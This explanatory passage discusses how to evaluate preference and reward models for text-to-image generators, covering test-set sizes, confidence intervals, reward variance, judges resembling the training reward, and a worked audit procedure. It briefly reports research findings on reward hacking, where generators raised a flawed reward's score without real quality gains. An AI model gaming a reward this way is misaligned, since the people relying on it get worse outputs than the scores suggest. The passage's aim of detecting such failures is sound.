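A public benchmark may reveal little about how well a model agrees with a particular group or person. *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested four image reward models on 500 pairs from a Southeast Asian dataset, and the best agreed with the human scores 46.6% of the time, no better than chance. *Omni-Reward* (2025) comes closer to measuring agreement with an individual by testing judges on preferences that people have written out.

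A preference model can also predict human choices accurately without reliably judging whether an image matches its description. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the image fixed and asking models which of two descriptions fitted it. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 scored 50–52% on object positions and 53–56% on counting. HPSv3 started from a vision-language model that was good at such tasks. Preference training raised its accuracy on human choices from 56.6% to 66.8% but lowered its average on the visual tests from 89.4% to 76.5%.

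Su and colleagues explain that the two images in a preference pair often differ in style as well as content, so a model can predict many choices from style alone. For the blue rose, a useful extra test would be a few dozen pairs in which the images differ only in whether there is a second rose.

### How many labels can one spare for testing?

Suppose the model predicts 75 of 100 held-out choices correctly. The standard error is √(0.75 · 0.25 / 100), or 4.3 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors either way runs from 66.5% to 83.5%. That is too wide to distinguish a mediocre model from a rather good one.

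Someone with 500 labels in total loses a training label for every one they keep for testing.

| Kept for testing | Left for training | Interval around a measured 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 450 | ±12.0 points |
| 100 | 400 | ±8.5 points |
| 200 | 300 | ±6.0 points |
| 250 | 250 | ±5.4 points |

A confidence interval of ±2 points on accuracy would take about 1,800 test labels. Having 50 or 100 is enough to detect a model that has learned nothing, but not to tell which of two decent models is better. Published benchmarks can also be too small. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) lists one with 170 samples, which gives ±6.5 points at 75% accuracy.

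Cross-validation makes fuller use of the labels. One splits the 500 into five groups and trains five models, each on four groups, testing it on the fifth. Every label is then used once for testing, which narrows the interval to roughly ±4 points, and the final model can still train on all 500. Images that started from nearly the same noise must stay in the same group. HERO makes many such images, and a random split would put near-copies in both the training and test data, which would overstate the model's agreement with people.

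*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual confidence interval is unreliable below a few hundred data points. For agreement on 75 out of 100, the usual interval is still close to Wilson's, which works better on small samples and runs from 66% to 82%. But for 20 out of 20, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, while an exact calculation gives 83% to 100%.

Testing many versions and keeping the best also inflates its measured accuracy. If ten models all have a true accuracy of 75% and their test errors are independent, the best of them will score about 82% on 100 labels.

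### Does higher accuracy produce a better generator?

A preference model that scores well on accuracy tests usually also chooses well when it only has to pick the best of several outputs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate model is always optimal for this. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers from a language model, and the correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

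Training is different because accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. A model that gives a good rose 0.51 and a bad one 0.49 is as accurate as a model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1, but the difference that drives a policy-gradient update is 40 times smaller. Razin and colleagues call the variance of the scores across the generator's own outputs the reward variance. For language models, they prove that the time needed to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to

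(reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower bound on training time rises tenfold. Low variance makes both the gradient and the higher derivatives small, so the gradient can't grow quickly. The proof covers models that write one word or word fragment at a time, not diffusion models.

Multiplying every score by 40 would enlarge the gap in the rose example, so the researchers put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A model with low variance on that scale gives the generator's usual outputs nearly equal scores and separates outputs that the generator rarely makes.

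They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, treating a strong reward model's scores as the ground truth. The reward models they trained differed in how many training pairs came from the generator being tuned. They made one more by compressing the ground-truth scores into a narrower range without changing their order.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the generator's outputs | Accuracy on other models' outputs | Reward variance |
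|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the generator | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| Half from the generator | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| None from the generator | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| True order, squeezed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

The perfectly accurate model improved the generator more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' outputs. The negative correlation is partly due to the squeezed model, and Razin and colleagues caution that it isn't a general rule. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

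High variance in a reward model's scores speeds up training even when the scores are wrong. In a second experiment, the reward model with the highest variance was inaccurate. Training on it raised its own score the most, but true quality did not rise as much. Reward models that were accurate on other models' outputs but not on the generator's own were less effective for training and tended to cause reward hacking. A held-out test is therefore much more informative if its images come from the current generator.

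Other studies also find a loose link between accuracy and training results. Malik and colleagues trained a language model against 17 reward models. The worst reward models could be identified by their benchmark scores, but those scoring between about 50 and 68 gave similar results. The exceptions were reward models that had started from a different base model than the generator or learned from different prompts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top models, a higher score on the first RewardBench was associated with worse results after training.

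For images, *DiT-Reward* (2026) compared its latent scorer with HPSv3, which learned from the same preference data. The two scorers are within two points of each other on HPDv3, but GPT-5 and Gemini, used as graders instead of people, gave the generator tuned on DiT-Reward higher grades than the one tuned on HPSv3 at all 18 checkpoints.

Malik and colleagues' benchmark also includes a test of score gaps that would suit the roses. Some questions, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, have several right answers, and the score gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the gap among the right ones. Likewise, two good roses should differ less in score than a good rose and a bad one.

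### When the grader resembles the reward

The choice of judge can decide the result of a comparison. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared two ways of getting correct images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. One took a single image from a version fine-tuned on an object detector's verdicts. The other drew 16 images from the original model and used a vision-language model to pick one. For 398 prompts, people judged one image from each method without knowing which method had produced it, and two automatic judges scored the same images.

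| Judge | Best of 16 correct | Fine-tuned correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Object detector, similar to the training reward | 59.5% | 70.4% |
| Vision-language model, similar to the picker | 77.1% | 76.6% |

People put the fine-tuned generator 5.5 points ahead. The detector roughly doubled that lead, and the vision-language model erased it.

The detector accepted 89.7% of the fine-tuned generator's correct images but only 78.9% of the correct picks from the original generator. The vision-language model accepted 18.8% of the fine-tuned generator's wrong images but 34.7% of the wrong picks. A similar model had scored each pick above 15 other images, so the wrong picks tended to have faults that such models miss. A judge that is accurate on random images can therefore fail on selected ones. The detector's error could be due to chance, given the number of tests in the study,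 but the evidence for the vision-language model's error is stronger.

The score used in training is even weaker evidence. If it doesn't rise, the training has failed, but a rise doesn't show whether the images got better or worse.

A second, related reward model can reveal errors that only the first one makes, but not errors they share. Yan and Cheng therefore don't count a rise in both scores as independent evidence that people are more satisfied. A different kind of scorer can help signal a problem. When Feng and colleagues used direct gradients from HPSv3 to train Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the HPSv3 score rose from 8.55 to 10.84, but MUSIQ, an image-quality measure that was not a training target, fell from 73.2 to 67.0. Such a drop is a reason to look at the images, though a steady MUSIQ score would not have shown that they contained the right objects.

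Simulated raters, like those of Asghari and colleagues, let researchers check a method against a known truth and repeat the test with different amounts of noise. The results show how the method would work if people behaved like the simulation, but researchers need data from real people to test that assumption.

For a private goal, the person who gave the labels is the right judge. But they may hope to see an improvement, and after several rounds they may no longer notice a gradual change in style. Hiding which generator made each image guards against bias from that hope, but it doesn't help them notice the change in style. Yan and Cheng add that one-off ratings of finished images provide little evidence about people whose goals change as they work.

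### A checking procedure for the blue rose

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A person wants one blue rose in a vase and can give 500 good/bad labels. They use 300 to train the preference model, 60 for a held-out test, 100 for a blind comparison and 40 for an audit. They write down the rule in step 6 before seeing any results, much as Bhatnagar fixed the main test in advance.

1. Set the 60 test labels aside before training. The model classifies 50 of them correctly, or 83%, with an interval of 72% to 91%. Calling every image bad would give about 65%, so the model has learned something.

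2. After tuning, compare the generators blind. The person draws 50 new initial noises, makes one image from each with the original generator and one with the tuned generator, and labels all 100 in shuffled order. Both images are good for 15 noises, only the tuned one for 22, only the original for 3, and neither for 10. The success rate has risen from 36% to 74%, a gain of 38 points, give or take 17. A small gain would need a much larger test. When Bhatnagar had people check only 80 prompts, the gap came out at 1.3 points, with an interval that easily included zero.

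3. Ask new raters. Two people who haven't seen the earlier images judge the same 100 against the written goal and accept 36 and 38 of the 50 tuned images, close to the owner's 37. They then look at all the tuned images on one page, next to the originals, and describe anything odd. Their taste in vases doesn't matter here, but they may notice a drift towards animation that the owner has missed.

4. Audit the highest scores. The tuned generator makes 1,000 images, and the owner labels the 20 with the highest scores mixed with 20 random ones. Only 12 of the top 20 are good, compared with 15 of the random 20. That difference could be chance, but seven of the eight failures at the top have the same purple haze, which points to an error in the preference model.

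5. Check calibration. A model is calibrated if, among images to which it gives an 80% chance of being good, about 80% are good. A model can rank images well without this, and Feng and colleagues note that their latent scores preserve a ranking but are not calibrated. On the 50 tuned images from step 2, the rose model predicts 92% good on average, but the owner accepted 74%. Refitting the scale and offset of the scores to the new labels would correct the general overconfidence. It would not change the order of the images, so the hazy ones would stay on top.

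6. Apply the rule. Training continues while the score and the blind success rate rise together. The owner relabels if the score rises without the success rate, if predicted and observed success differ by more than 15 points, or if the audit finds a repeated fault. They stop at 90% success, or after two rounds of relabelling without a clear gain, and keep the generator that did best in the blind comparisons.

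The 18-point calibration gap and the haze are both reasons to collect new labels. If the owner can collect another 100, they should label the tuned generator's images, including hazy ones. They should then refit the model, resume training and repeat the blind comparison with new noises. The 60 test labels are for the old generator's images, so the owner can now move them to the training set and replace them with labels on new images. The last comparison before stopping should use more than 50 images per generator, because 45 good images out of 50 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 79% to 96%.
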